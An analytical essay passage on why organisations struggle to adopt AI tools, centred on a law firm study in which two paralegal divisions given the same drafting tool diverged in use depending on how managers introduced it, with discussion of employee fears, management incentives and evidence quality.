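The most detailed recent case comes from a law firm that Arvind Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim observed for nearly two years. Stanford University's HAI research institute described their work in October 2026. The firm gave two divisions the same AI tool, which the researchers call LawBot, for drafting contracts and non-disclosure agreements. The divisions were almost identical in size, type of legal work, pay and promotion.

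In the first division, the manager presented LawBot to the paralegals as a way to draft faster and shorten turnaround times. The paralegals used it for the documents they already produced and did not look for other uses. Some told the researchers that they felt like cogs in a machine.

In the second division, the manager began by asking the paralegals which tasks they found most boring and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. The division then provided formal training, weekly lunches to share what people had learned, question sessions with the supplier, mentoring on harder work such as legal research, and weekly time to experiment. The paralegals began using LawBot for research and case analysis, swapped tips, and lobbied to attend strategy meetings with the attorneys. They used LawBot 58% more than the first division and experimented with it 70% more.

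Karunakaran argues that the manager's promise of better jobs would have been "cheap talk" without the time and training. The second division got both the promise and this support, so the case cannot show how much each contributed. The case also compares only one division of each kind, so the difference could come from the managers, since one who asks such questions may be better at running a team in other ways.

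The outcome measured was use, so the second division used LawBot more but did not necessarily produce more. Suppose LawBot saved each paralegal in the first division two hours a week, and 58% more use saved 58% more time in the second. The extra saving would be about 1.2 hours. If the lunches and practice sessions took two hours a week, the second division would be behind the first until its paralegals found more valuable uses or needed less practice. The first division used LawBot less, but may still have got the faster drafting its manager asked for.

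### Unclear purposes, fear and unchanged work

The same researchers interviewed 184 employees at the law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Employees required to use AI said that it had taken the meaning out of their work. One hesitated to learn new skills because they might be out of date within a month. This fear differs from the one Ma describes because a promise of job security would not remove it. These workers doubted that learning was worth the effort even if they stayed.

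At a private dinner for heads of personnel that Peck attended in autumn 2026, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. Brian Elliott, of the consulting firm that hosted the dinner, said that AI had sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it. A company in that situation can have enthusiastic programmers and still release products no sooner, because the delay is in work that nobody has redesigned.

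Middle managers have reasons to choose the narrower use. A manager whose bosses watch turnaround times will present a tool as a way to shorten them, as the first manager at the law firm did, and will find it hard to justify hours of experimenting. Executives are under growing pressure too. The recruiter Jeff Christian told Peck that some companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their executives because those executives could not make the shift to AI. The threat of replacement might make them commit in earnest, but it might equally lead them to favour projects designed to look good within a quarter.

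Some reluctance to adopt AI is reasonable. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consultancy AlixPartners, said that banks were holding back because they might be liable if hackers got in or an AI agent spent a customer's money wrongly. A questionnaire could easily record this as a cautious culture. Many of the people who blame culture also benefit from that explanation. Hornby's firm was getting more business from companies unsure what to do with AI. Peck notes that the AI company Anthropic, in its filing to go public, named resistance to change inside organisations as an obstacle to its growth, and a supplier has an incentive to blame its customers' habits rather than its product.

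Academic interview studies avoid that conflict of interest, but their samples can be very small. Mutale and El-Gayar (2025), in *The Impact of Organizational Culture on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption and Performance*, interviewed nine technology leaders at American organisations, whose answers pointed to culture, senior support and rules for data. A sample of that size can suggest which factors to investigate, but cannot show how often they matter.

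### Orders from the top and experiments from below

Kotter's advice to start with urgency suits a mandate, in which the chief executive announces that everyone must use AI and sets a deadline. Rousseau and ten Have think creating urgency often backfires, because overworked or frightened people are bad at changing how they work. They favour change that employees start themselves, which can be slow but lasts when it improves daily work and managers support it. They think a transformation also needs change led from the top.

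The AI evidence mostly agrees, though none of these studies compares a mandate with voluntary use at otherwise similar companies. Employees at the three companies resented compulsory use, and when the company with a target for AI queries lowered it, the queries that disappeared were mainly irrelevant. However, McKinsey reports that high-performing companies more often count AI use in performance reviews, so pressure from above may do less harm where leaders also pay for training and redesign.

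The law firm also arranged for its paralegals to experiment. It chose and paid for LawBot, and a manager set aside the hours. The paralegals could find out better than any senior manager which of their tasks the tool suited, but they could not act on everything they learned alone. They might discover that LawBot left them time for strategy work, but someone more senior had to decide whether to let them into the meetings.
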